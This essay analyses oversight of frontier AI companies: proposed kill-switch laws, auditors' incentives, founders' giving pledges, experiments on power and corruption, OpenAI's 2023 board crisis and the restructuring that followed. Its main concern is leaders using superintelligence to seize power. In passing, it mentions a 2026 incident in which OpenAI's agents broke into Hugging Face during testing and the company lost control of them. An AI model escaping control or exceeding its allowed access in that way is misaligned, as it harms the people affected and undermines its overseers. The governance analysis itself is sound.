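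Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day. Anthropic's revenue was about $186 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so it could pay such a fine. A leader who believed he was weeks from superintelligence might decide the fine was worth paying. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside a test of an unreleased model.

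| Check | Position in early December 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | METR is working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has promised to adopt the idea | Company promises and private agreements |
| White House accord | External auditors due by December 31, 2026 | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Binding once in force, unless Congress overrides it |
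| FRONTIER Act | A House bill that its sponsors may rewrite | None unless Congress passes it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | None unless Congress passes it |

Amodei has himself asked for binding rules. In June 2026 he called for compulsory testing by outsiders and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast companies let AI improve itself. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents the proposal as a minimum and opposes any broad override of state laws.

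A company's leader has reason to want rules that also bind his rivals, since he can then be careful without losing the race. The leader in the rush-or-delay example would have signed such an agreement out of self-interest. But large companies can also gain from rules that smaller competitors struggle to afford to follow, so a company's support for a rule is weak evidence that the rule serves the public.

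### Overseers have incentives too

An auditor is an agent of whoever hires it. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a laboratory and expects to keep the work for ten years. If a harsh but honest report brings a 20 percent chance of losing the client, it costs the auditor $10 million on average. Staying silent might bring a 5 percent chance of a scandal that costs the auditor $100 million, or $5 million on average. An auditor that cared only about money would stay silent. If a public agency appointed auditors for fixed terms, the laboratory could not dismiss them, and the same auditor would do better by reporting honestly.

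Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, and CNA reports that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. METR obtained much better terms. As a nonprofit with no financial stake in Anthropic, it has less to lose than the auditor in the example, but it still needs access, and a company that disliked its findings could invite someone else next time. As one protection, METR promises to describe the limits of its access in its report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Readers can then judge how much a clean report is worth.

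Even if evaluators are honest, there may be too few of them. Jacob Krell, a director at the security firm Suzu Labs, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI laboratory. Their employee-level access gives them far more documents than they can read. Krell is not neutral, since his firm works in AI security, but large banks do have whole teams of resident examiners.

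Governments want things besides safety. A president may want his country's companies to stay ahead of China's, or may want those companies' goodwill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia on November 12 while the board was reportedly preparing to remove him. He returned 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied the board on his behalf. The dispute was not about AI safety, but Nvidia had signed an accord that relies on independent directors, and Trump had sponsored that accord.

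Legislators also have their own interests. In an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice, so members of Congress have good reason to be seen doing something. Like any agent, they will tend to favor work their principals can see. A televised hearing impresses voters more than a year spent hiring engineers who can judge the quality of an audit. Lau and colleagues also note a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' powers.

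Defenders of outside checks can accept all this, because imperfect overseers can be enough if they want different things from the group and from one another. Suppose the leader tries to seize control only if his chance of success is above 60 percent, and every overseer gives in to pressure half the time, which leaves each with a 15 percent chance of catching him. Four overseers working independently would still reduce his chance of success to 52 percent, so he wouldn't try. An auditor who wants to keep a client, a legislator who wants votes and a rival company that wants to embarrass a competitor are unlikely to all give in at the same time.

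More overseers can also mean that each one leaves the hard work to the others, as a company's many small shareholders do. A law can reduce this problem by giving each overseer a particular job and requiring a public record of who did it. It is harder to guard against a government that captures all the overseers at once. For this reason, Forethought wants power divided within governments as well as within companies, and handing a superintelligence to the state would not by itself satisfy people who hold this view.

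### Theft and misuse

Sharing a powerful capability among more organizations creates more opportunities for someone to steal or misuse it. If each organization with access to a dangerous system has a 1 percent chance of letting it fall into the wrong hands, the overall chance with twenty organizations is about 18 percent. Yudkowsky thought a leak of the code could kill everyone, and if he was right, twenty organizations would be far too many.

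But wider access makes a coup less likely to succeed, because a leader who wants to take over a country needs capabilities that others lack. A terrorist, however, can do harm with capabilities that many people have. The best number of organizations with access to a capability therefore depends on which danger is greater. It might be sensible to give several institutions an AI system that is good at finding weaknesses in computer defences, since they could use it to protect themselves. The case for sharing a system that is good at designing weapons is much weaker.

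Forethought proposes sharing capabilities with multiple independent stakeholders, but expects companies to keep the most dangerous ones from the public for safety reasons. It also calls for strong security. Safeguards that stop a chief executive from secretly using an unrestricted system should also make the system harder to steal.

A company could also let a legislature or a court's experts use a system on the company's computers, with a record of every request, so that they never have a copy to lose. But whoever runs the computers can cut them off, and a leader who planned to seize power would probably do that first. They would at least know that something had changed, but this would help only if they still had some way to act on it.

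## Whether altruism can be seen from outside and whether it lasts

Outside checks cost money, slow the work down and give more people a chance to leak it. A project led by altruists could manage with fewer checks, but only if the people who would do the checking could tell that the leaders were altruists. Suppose a board thinks its new chief executive is 80 percent likely to be an altruist who needs no supervision. The board will lose 100 if it leaves him unsupervised and he isn't an altruist, and it will lose 5 if it supervises him, whether or not he is one. Leaving him unsupervised therefore has an expected loss of 20, so the board should supervise him until it is more than 95 percent sure that he is an altruist. Until then, the board saves nothing on supervision even if he is one.

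Rival leaders have the same difficulty. Two of them may both be willing to slow down for humanity's sake, but if neither can tell that the other is willing, both have a reason to keep going.

### What a pledge can reveal

Anyone can claim to care about humanity, so economists look for a costly signal, an act that reveals a motive because someone without that motive would not find it worth doing. The idea goes back to Michael Spence's work in the 1970s on why employers value degrees. He showed that a degree can reveal ability even if the student learns nothing, as long as less able people find it harder to get.

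Suppose a candidate to lead a project can pledge money to charity at a cost of 40. An altruist gets satisfaction worth 60 percent of that from the good it does, so his net cost is 16, while a selfish person's is the full 40. Whether either pledges depends on how much he gains from being trusted.

| What being trusted is worth | Altruist's gain from pledging | Selfish person's gain from pledging | Who pledges |
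|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6 | −30 | Nobody |
| 30 | 14 | −10 | Only the altruist |
| 100 | 84 | 60 | Both |

A pledge identifies an altruist when trust is worth 30, but it gives a board no information when trust is worth 100. In that case, a board that thought a candidate was 80 percent likely to be an altruist should still think so after he pledges.

A larger pledge would work again. If trust is worth 100, a pledge of 120 costs the selfish person more than he would gain, but costs the altruist only 48. In general, the pledge has to be between 1 and 2.5 times what the trust is worth. This becomes impossible when the prize is very large, because people can't pledge more than they have. If the reward for being trusted is command of a superintelligence, even a billionaire may not own enough to deter an imitator.

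The pledge must also be hard to break. If a selfish person expects a one-in-four chance of having to pay, a pledge of 40 costs him 10 on average, so he will make it if being trusted is worth 30 to him. The example also treats altruism as a single trait, but a person may gladly give up money and still be unwilling to give up power.

### The Anthropic founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away most of their shares in the company. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) described the pledge as 80 percent of their wealth, when Forbes put each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the prospectus narrows the pledge to 80 percent of their personal equity in Anthropic. At the price of the November share offering, the pledged shares are worth about $112 billion.

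*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) quotes the prospectus's description of the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with the timing, amounts and recipients still undecided. Nobody could sue a founder who changed his mind. He would lose some of his reputation, and perhaps some employees who had believed him. That loss might be serious while the company still needed their goodwill, but it would matter much less to someone who already controlled a superintelligence.

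Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026), a Turkish newspaper report, stresses that the founders have not yet handed out any of the money. They agreed not to dispose of their shares for up to a year after the offering, so the delay isn't a sign of bad faith. They may be able to release some of the shares around May 2027 and the rest by that November. However, AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary said at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings program for children. Such a gift would help children, but it could also buy goodwill from a government that Anthropic needs.

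Other rich people's record of keeping promises to give away their wealth is discouraging. The Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates and Warren Buffett helped launch in 2010, asks billionaires to give away at least half their wealth. Only about 36 percent of the original signers who have since died had given away that much. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted by AsiaOne, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expects donors from AI companies to feel more urgency.

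Even a founder who keeps the promise may find it less painful than it looks. He could buy little for himself with $20 billion that he couldn't buy with the $4 billion he would keep. He would also keep his vote. As Sataua points out, a founder stays in the company that casts the founders' 50.1 percent as long as he keeps 2 percent of the Class A shares he held at the offering. He could give away the other 98 percent, keep shares worth about $400 million, and have as much say as before. So the pledge is some evidence that the founders don't mainly want money, but it can't show how much they want control, because they can fulfill it without giving up any.

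A founder who means to honor the pledge may be as eager to launch as one who plans to keep all the money. Each founder owns about 1.3 percent of Anthropic, so a launch that added $100 billion to the company's value would make him about $1.3 billion richer. Under the pledge he would keep about $270 million of that, which reduces his personal incentive to launch. But an altruist also cares about the other billion, because he could spend it on saving lives.

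An earlier and much smaller promise by Dario Amodei may be better evidence. In 2010, as a student, he became the 43rd member of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Anthropic didn't exist yet, and as a student he had little to gain from being trusted. His pledge therefore fits the middle row of the table, where only the altruist pledges. According to Takvim, at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees have made the same pledge.

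So did Sam Bankman-Fried, member number 1,888, who went to prison for fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. He may have been an imitator, or he may have sincerely believed that the good he could do with a vast fortune justified gambling with other people's money. His customers would have been wrong to trust him in either case, so even a signal that perfectly identified altruists would not be enough to identify who is safe to trust.

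A completed gift is better evidence of altruism than a promise. AsiaOne reports that Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not personally profit from it. Unlike the founders, they can't simply change their minds. But they don't run the company, so it matters less what they would do with power over it.

Canelakes reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its program for donating shares. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer employees pledge. Suppose the pledge of 40 in the signalling example were matched three to one, so that the charity received 160. The altruist's satisfaction would be 96, so he would pledge even if nobody was watching. The selfish person would still lose 40. Matching therefore leads more altruists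 to pledge without reducing what a selfish person would lose by imitating them. But Anthropic's employees also gain votes by pledging, and a selfish person might want those.

### Pay and rival offers

People can also show that they care about something besides money by working for less. Sam Altman received no shares in OpenAI when it restructured in 2025, although a 1 percent stake would have been worth about $5 billion. That is fairly good evidence that he isn't running OpenAI for the pay, but he was already rich from other investments, and people who want power will often give up money for it.

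Amodei's pay is harder to interpret. According to The Straits Times, he made nearly $18 million in 2025 and his sister Daniela made $16.4 million, mostly in shares and options. His stake as a founder is worth about a thousand times his pay that year, so working for nothing would not have made his motives any clearer.

In 2025, Meta offered researchers at rival laboratories packages reportedly worth $100 million or more, and Amodei said that plenty of his staff had turned such offers down. Their refusals look like the commitment that the Singularity Institute had wanted from its team, but a selfish person who expected Anthropic's shares to rise enough would have stayed too. Suppose a researcher would have forfeited $20 million in shares by leaving when the company was worth $183 billion. At the offering, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, so those shares would have been worth about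 $164 million if it had issued no new ones in the meantime.

A refusal may also not last. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly rejected an offer from Meta that could have been worth $1.5 billion over several years, a description Meta disputed. He joined Meta a few months later. Anthropic's founders have stayed together for more than five years, but each had a rapidly growing fortune in the company. Their decision to leave OpenAI in 2020 is stronger evidence about their motives, because nobody could know then that their new company would succeed, but leaving also gave them a company of their own to run.

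Resigning can be a much stronger signal. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also pledged part of his income to charity, left Anthropic in September 2026, reportedly before his shares had vested, and warned that superintelligence could escape human control. Someone who mainly wanted money would have stayed. But a person who proves his motives by resigning also loses most of his influence over the project. If 50 of 100 staff are altruists and 20 of them resign in protest, altruists fall from half the staff to 30 of the remaining 80.

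A company can also give up money. In its prospectus, Anthropic said it chose not to build image and video generators, which would have sold well, to save its computing power for research and safety. It also restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. These decisions cost sales, but a company short of computing power might also drop video to sell more of its other products.

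thezvi thought that Anthropic used the prospectus to play down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. The company was writing for investors, who may worry if a company seems too altruistic. Safety researchers want to hear that a leader would sacrifice profits, and investors want to hear that he wouldn't sacrifice very much. He needs both groups, so what he tells either of them is weak evidence of what he would do.

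### What OpenAI's founders believed of one another

Colleagues see far more of a leader than investors or the public do. In 2017, four of OpenAI's founders tried to agree on who should control it, and their private emails show how much they had learned about one another's motives. The emails became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, and OpenAI's replies to it.

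OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity. By the summer of 2017, its leaders thought that donations would never pay for the computers they needed, so they discussed setting up a company. Musk, the main donor, wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew.

On September 20, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman with their doubts. They told Musk that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control" of AGI. He had said he did not want such control, but the negotiation had convinced them that control was extremely important to him. All of them feared that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could use AGI to become a dictator, and Sutskever and Brockman argued that it made no sense to respond by creating a structure in which Musk could become one.

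They had doubts about Altman too. They said they didn't understand his "cost function", or why he cared so much about being chief executive. His reasons seemed to have changed, and they asked him whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it fitted with his political goals.

Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. Otherwise, he said, he would be a fool paying for them to create a start-up. Two days later, his associate Shivon Zilis told him that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever. The negotiations failed, and Musk left OpenAI's board early the next year.

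These men had worked together for nearly two years on a mission they all professed, and each had given up money, time or a better-paid job for it. They still could not tell whether the others wanted to prevent a dictatorship or to be in charge. An outsider reading their public statements is unlikely to do better. Negotiators have reasons to exaggerate their suspicions, but Sutskever and Brockman risked losing their main donor by stating theirs.

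Brockman also kept a journal, which the court released in 2026. In it he asked himself what would get him to $1 billion. He also wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk by turning it into a company without him, which he called "pretty morally bankrupt". The journal is better evidence of his motives than a pledge would be, because he wasn't writing to impress anyone. But it doesn't settle whether he was selfish or altruistic, since he evidently wanted both to be rich and to behave well, and lawyers on each side could choose the entries that suited them.

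Anthropic's founders seem to have avoided a fight like this by giving themselves one vote each. None of them has to be sure of any one colleague's motives, though each still depends on the majority.

### Experiments on power and conduct

Even if a board could see that a leader was an altruist when it appointed him, he might change once he had power. Studying real careers can't settle whether power corrupts people, because people who are already corrupt may be more likely to seek it. Many psychologists have instead asked volunteers to remember or imagine being powerful, but volunteers can sometimes guess from such instructions how the experimenter expects them to behave.

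*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments, with 478 and 240 participants, based on a game in which one player alone decides how to divide a sum of real money. The experimenters chose the leaders, so ambitious people could not volunteer for the role. Some leaders had more followers than others, and some had more ways to divide the money. A leader could always raise his own pay, but for every 5 units he gained, his followers lost 6.

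In the first experiment, leaders with more followers or more options took more at the group's expense. In the second, leaders made repeated decisions after learning what the participants thought a responsible leader should do. Leaders who scored as more honest on a personality test behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. Leaders with both a lot of power and high testosterone behaved worst.

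Bendahan and colleagues suggest that power dulls the discomfort of breaking a social norm. Suppose each extra unit a leader takes is worth 5 to him, and each unit beyond what others consider fair causes him discomfort worth 6. He stops at the fair amount. If power reduces the discomfort to 4, he takes as much as the rules allow. A fairly small drop in discomfort can therefore change his behavior greatly, and a board that had seen only his earlier restraint would have had no warning.

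*Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) reused this design with 445 business students, 177 of them leaders. Each leader had one or three followers and three or four ways to divide the money. Leaders with four options again acted more selfishly. Those with three followers reasoned about moral dilemmas in a less principled way, but there was only suggestive evidence that this made them more selfish.

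Leaders with four options also faced more temptation. They could earn up to €18.50, compared with €13.50 for leaders with three options, and could leave a follower with as little as €0.50 instead of €6.50. A leader whose motives had not changed might therefore still have taken more. The distinction between power and temptation matters little in practice for a superintelligence project, because its leader would have more of both than he had ever had before.

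Mead et al. (2018) tested whether power changes people themselves and found that it increased the sense of entitlement that forms part of narcissism, but only among people whose testosterone was already high. This is closer to evidence of a changed motive, though the study does not directly replicate the earlier experiments.

The conditions in all these studies differ greatly from those in a laboratory building superintelligence. The follow-up's leaders were students who stood to gain a few euros at the expense of one to three others. Whether someone would take €5 from a stranger in a game may not predict how he would behave when billions of lives were at stake or he was offered control of the world. The studies support the modest conclusion that a leader's good behavior before he has much power is an unreliable guide to how he will behave afterwards.

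### Changed motives, self-deception and selection

If a leader behaves worse after ten years in charge, his goals may have changed. Or he may have kept the same goals but persuaded himself that they require him to stay in charge. Or he may always have been like this and reached the top because of it. A project would need different safeguards in each case.

If power changes what people want, a project should limit how long anyone holds it, because choosing leaders carefully won't be enough. The finding that honesty did not protect leaders suggests that power does change people. But an earlier experiment cited by Bendahan and colleagues found that power made people more self-interested when morality mattered less to them. On that evidence, power mostly brings out motives people already have, and choosing leaders carefully would help more.

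A leader who deceives himself is harder to detect, because he isn't lying. Giurge and colleagues describe a study by Lammers and Stapel in which powerful people relied more on moral rules when a decision did not affect them, and more on consequences when it would benefit them. A leader who had promised to pause might similarly convince himself that breaking his promise would save more lives. He would pass any test of sincerity and might gladly pledge his fortune to charity. In their 2017 email, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return drive their decisions, and that they had not pushed Musk on control because they were content with their shares. They noticed this themselves, but a project can't count on its leaders to do so, so someone with no stake in the decision needs to review their reasons.

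Selection can put many ruthless people at the top of an organization even if power changes nobody. If one person in ten is ruthless, and ruthless people are five times as likely as others to reach the top, about 36 percent of leaders will be ruthless. The experiments can't measure this effect, because the experimenters appointed the leaders. One remedy is to prefer people who did not seek the job, although they may be less willing to do it well. Choosing leaders by their pledges would probably work for a while, until ambitious people learned to make the right pledges early, perhaps while still students.

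## Whether control rights hold when they are used

If a board cannot tell in advance which leaders will misuse power, it has to be able to remove one who does. A charter or trust agreement can give it that right, but people who have tried to use such rights over AI companies have often found them weaker than they looked.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) shows how someone can have formal authority, the right to decide, without real authority, which is effective control over decisions. In its model, a principal and an agent, such as a board and its chief executive, each try to learn which of several possible projects are good. If the board learns this, it picks the project it likes best. If not, it approves whatever the chief executive proposes, because his favorite will probably do the board some good and a blind choice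 could be disastrous. The chief executive then has real authority, although the board could overrule him at any time.

If the board is informed with probability E and the chief executive with probability e, his proposal goes through unexamined with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose the board's best project is worth 1 to it and his favorite is worth α to it on average. Being informed then gains the board 1 − αe, because an uninformed board still gets α on average whenever he is informed. If e is 0.9 and the effort of becoming informed with probability E lowers the board's payoff by kE²/2, the board chooses E = (1 − 0.9α)/k. In the table, α is 0.8 for a board that trusts him and 0.2 for one that doesn't, while k is 1 for a board with time to investigate and 4 for an overloaded one.

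| Board | Chance it can judge for itself | Chance his proposal goes through unexamined |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting, with time | 28% | 65% |
| Suspicious, with time | 82% | 16% |
| Trusting, overloaded | 7% | 84% |
| Suspicious, overloaded | 21% | 72% |

A board with too much to do approves more proposals without examining them than a board with time to spare, even if the busy board is more suspicious. Directors of an AI company mostly work part time and have to judge systems that few people understand. Aghion and Tirole found that an agent also has more real authority when decisions are urgent or when it has several superiors.

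In the model, the chief executive can also volunteer information that makes the board's investigation easier, but the board is then more likely to overrule him. He gains from volunteering it only if the board's favorite project would give him more than a fraction e of what his own would. With e = 0.9, he stays silent unless the two projects are almost equally good for him. So the board hears least from him when its aims differ most from his. He would have less reason to withhold information if the board couldn't overrule him.

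The board should approve proposals it hasn't examined only if it could tolerate the worst one he might make. Aghion and Tirole note that if one of the possible projects would harm the board, the board can refuse to approve anything until he shows that he isn't proposing that one. This works if he can give the board evidence it can check. With a superintelligence, there may be no such evidence, and the board would then have to either block every launch or take his word.

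The right to dismiss a chief executive resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. The agent acts without asking first, and the principal can step in later, though doing so is very disruptive, as when a legislature impeaches a president. A sensible principal puts up with many small disagreements and intervenes only when the agent's actions would do more harm than the intervention.

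Much of the harm from dismissing someone can depend on whether other people would leave too. Aghion and Tirole mention only in a footnote that an organization's wish to keep key people may affect who gets their way. Suppose a board thinks the company is worth 100 to its mission under a new chief executive and 70 under the present one, but only 10 if it dismisses him and the staff follow. The board should dismiss him only if it thinks the chance of the staff leaving is below a third. Even a board that knew everything about his conduct would have to back down if the staff's threat to leave were believable.

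### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

In November 2023, a nonprofit with six directors controlled OpenAI. The directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors, and could dismiss the chief executive at any time. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat on the board.

On November 17, four of the directors (Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner) dismissed Sam Altman. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that day. The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it, but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. She soon supported Altman's return, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming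 company Twitch.

On November 20, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might join the two men there unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

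The next day, the board agreed to take Altman back. D'Angelo was the only one of the four who kept his seat, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. In exchange, Altman and Brockman did not immediately return to the board, and Altman accepted an outside investigation.

The directors' reasons came out slowly. Toner said in 2024 that they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had misinformed them about the company's safety procedures. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that Altman had told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers thought a new model could skip a safety review, but that the company's top lawyer did not know where Altman had got that idea.

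In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors. The memo accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the evidence had come from Murati.

WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated, reached a milder conclusion in March 2024. It found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, but that the board had not dismissed him over concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that his conduct had not required them to remove him. OpenAI published only a summary, and Altman rejoined the board that month.

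Both accounts could be largely true. The directors may not have objected to any particular product and still have been right to worry about safety, because they could not oversee a company whose chief executive they did not believe.

### Why the staff took his side

The employees had a lot of money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Many employees also admired him, and the board had given them no reason to think less of him.

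Once the letter started to circulate, even employees who didn't care who ran OpenAI had reason to sign it. Suppose an employee's shares would be worth $3 million if the company survived under a new chief executive and nothing if most of his colleagues left. Suppose also that a job at Microsoft was worth $2 million to him. Staying would be better for him only if he thought the chance of a mass departure was below a third. After a few hundred colleagues had signed, he would probably sign too. So the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many employees thought Altman deserved to keep his job.

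Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made their threat to leave believable. Microsoft already had a license to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computers, so the staff could have continued much the same work there. Without the offer, 700 people would have had to find jobs separately, and most would have lost their colleagues and the system they were building. Nobody knows how many would have left.

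The board also made things easier for its opponents. Sutskever testified that the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced, and that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. The directors had no permanent successor ready, had not prepared Microsoft for the news, and never told the staff what Altman was supposed to have lied about. Publishing the memo might have won over some of the staff, but it would also have exposed the executives who supplied the evidence, and they would have had to work for Altman again if he returned. The case shows that a board can hold complete formal authority, use it lawfully, and lose within five days, though given the board's mistakes it doesn't prove that a popular chief executive always wins.

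### What the attorneys general obtained in 2025

The next people to use a legal right over OpenAI were more successful. In 2024, the company planned to end the nonprofit's control over its business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review that October and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser. Under Delaware law, she represented the nonprofit's beneficiaries. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) identifies them as "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, conducted his own investigation. In May 2025, OpenAI gave up the plan and said the nonprofit would stay in charge.

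The final terms, from October 2025, gave the nonprofit its current powers to appoint directors and stop releases. They also address the board's lack of information. The chair of the nonprofit's safety committee may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives everything its directors receive, including any further information on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, so executives cannot prevent a halt just by showing that they followed the rules. The nonprofit also has access to the company's models, research and employees.

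The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says that Bonta obtained concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets, and a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California.

The attorneys general succeeded partly because OpenAI needed their consent. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could have withheld at least $10 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025, and OpenAI was unlikely to manage that if two states objected. Two years earlier, the board had been in a weaker position than the staff because it needed them more than they needed it. The attorneys general also did not work for OpenAI or own its shares, and its employees could not force them out by signing a letter. But they lost much of their leverage once the restructuring was complete, because they would then have to sue instead of withholding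 consent.

The restructuring left in place one cause of the 2023 defeat, which was that staff could continue their work at Microsoft. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft kept its rights to the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models until 2030 or until someone verifies that AGI exists, whichever comes first. If the nonprofit dismissed another chief executive, his staff might therefore still have that option.

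Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The nonprofit arguably tried to do so when it dismissed Altman, but the attempt failed, which supports Weissman's point.

### A year under the new terms

The terms gave the nonprofit a year to find a second director who was not also on the company's board. About six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, one of the few people Yudkowsky had thought might be fit to lead such a project. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a page by critics of the restructuring, notes that this left nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors on both boards. Two of those nine, both from finance, had joined in July.

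The critics also describe a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with Cerebras, a chip company, about two months after the restructuring. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all had personal stakes in Cerebras. If that is right, several people who are supposed to put the mission first also have a personal financial reason to want OpenAI to keep buying computing power.

*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) said that there was a meaningful risk of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term, and that the industry was not on track to make that risk acceptable. Christiano joined the safety committee because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably. He wrote that people should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and did not ask them to trust the committee because he was on it.

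Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI presented this as its own choice, so we can't tell from it whether the committee could have stopped a model that Altman wanted to release.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder case for the committee, because OpenAI's executives did not know about it either. The California Department of Justice says in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it days later. The chair of the safety committee is entitled to whatever the company's directors know, but this did not help him while the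 directors knew nothing about the break-in. The committee's authority covers how OpenAI develops its models as well as their release, but to use that authority here, its members would have had to find the weakness in the testing environment themselves.

Bonta sued on November 16, 2026, under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, which is meant to restrain the company. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from risky practices. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also said that it had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

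Bonta has also had trouble getting information. He served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September, but his office says the company has not answered its detailed questions about these attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A court can force OpenAI to answer, though a lawsuit may take years.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, as a donor, tried to enforce the nonprofit's purpose. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and argued that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust by turning it into a business that made people rich. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring. Winning would have given him more power over OpenAI than its directors managed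 to exercise in 2023.

Musk's lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos, the Daily Journal reports. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations had not been specific enough to create a charitable trust. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that they repeatedly pointed to the nonprofit's stake in the company, by then worth about $200 billion. The stake shows that the charity is wealthy, but Musk also objected to what it had become.

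On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, so the court never decided who was right. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Because he filed in 2024, the first claim could not rest on harms he knew about, or should have known about, before August 2021, and the cutoff for the second was August 2022. Musk said he had understood the full change only in 2023. OpenAI answered that he had been so close to the company that he should have noticed earlier.

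A time limit like this makes it hard for outsiders to sue a secretive organization. They may have too little evidence to win at the first sign of trouble, and they may lose the right to sue while they wait for more.

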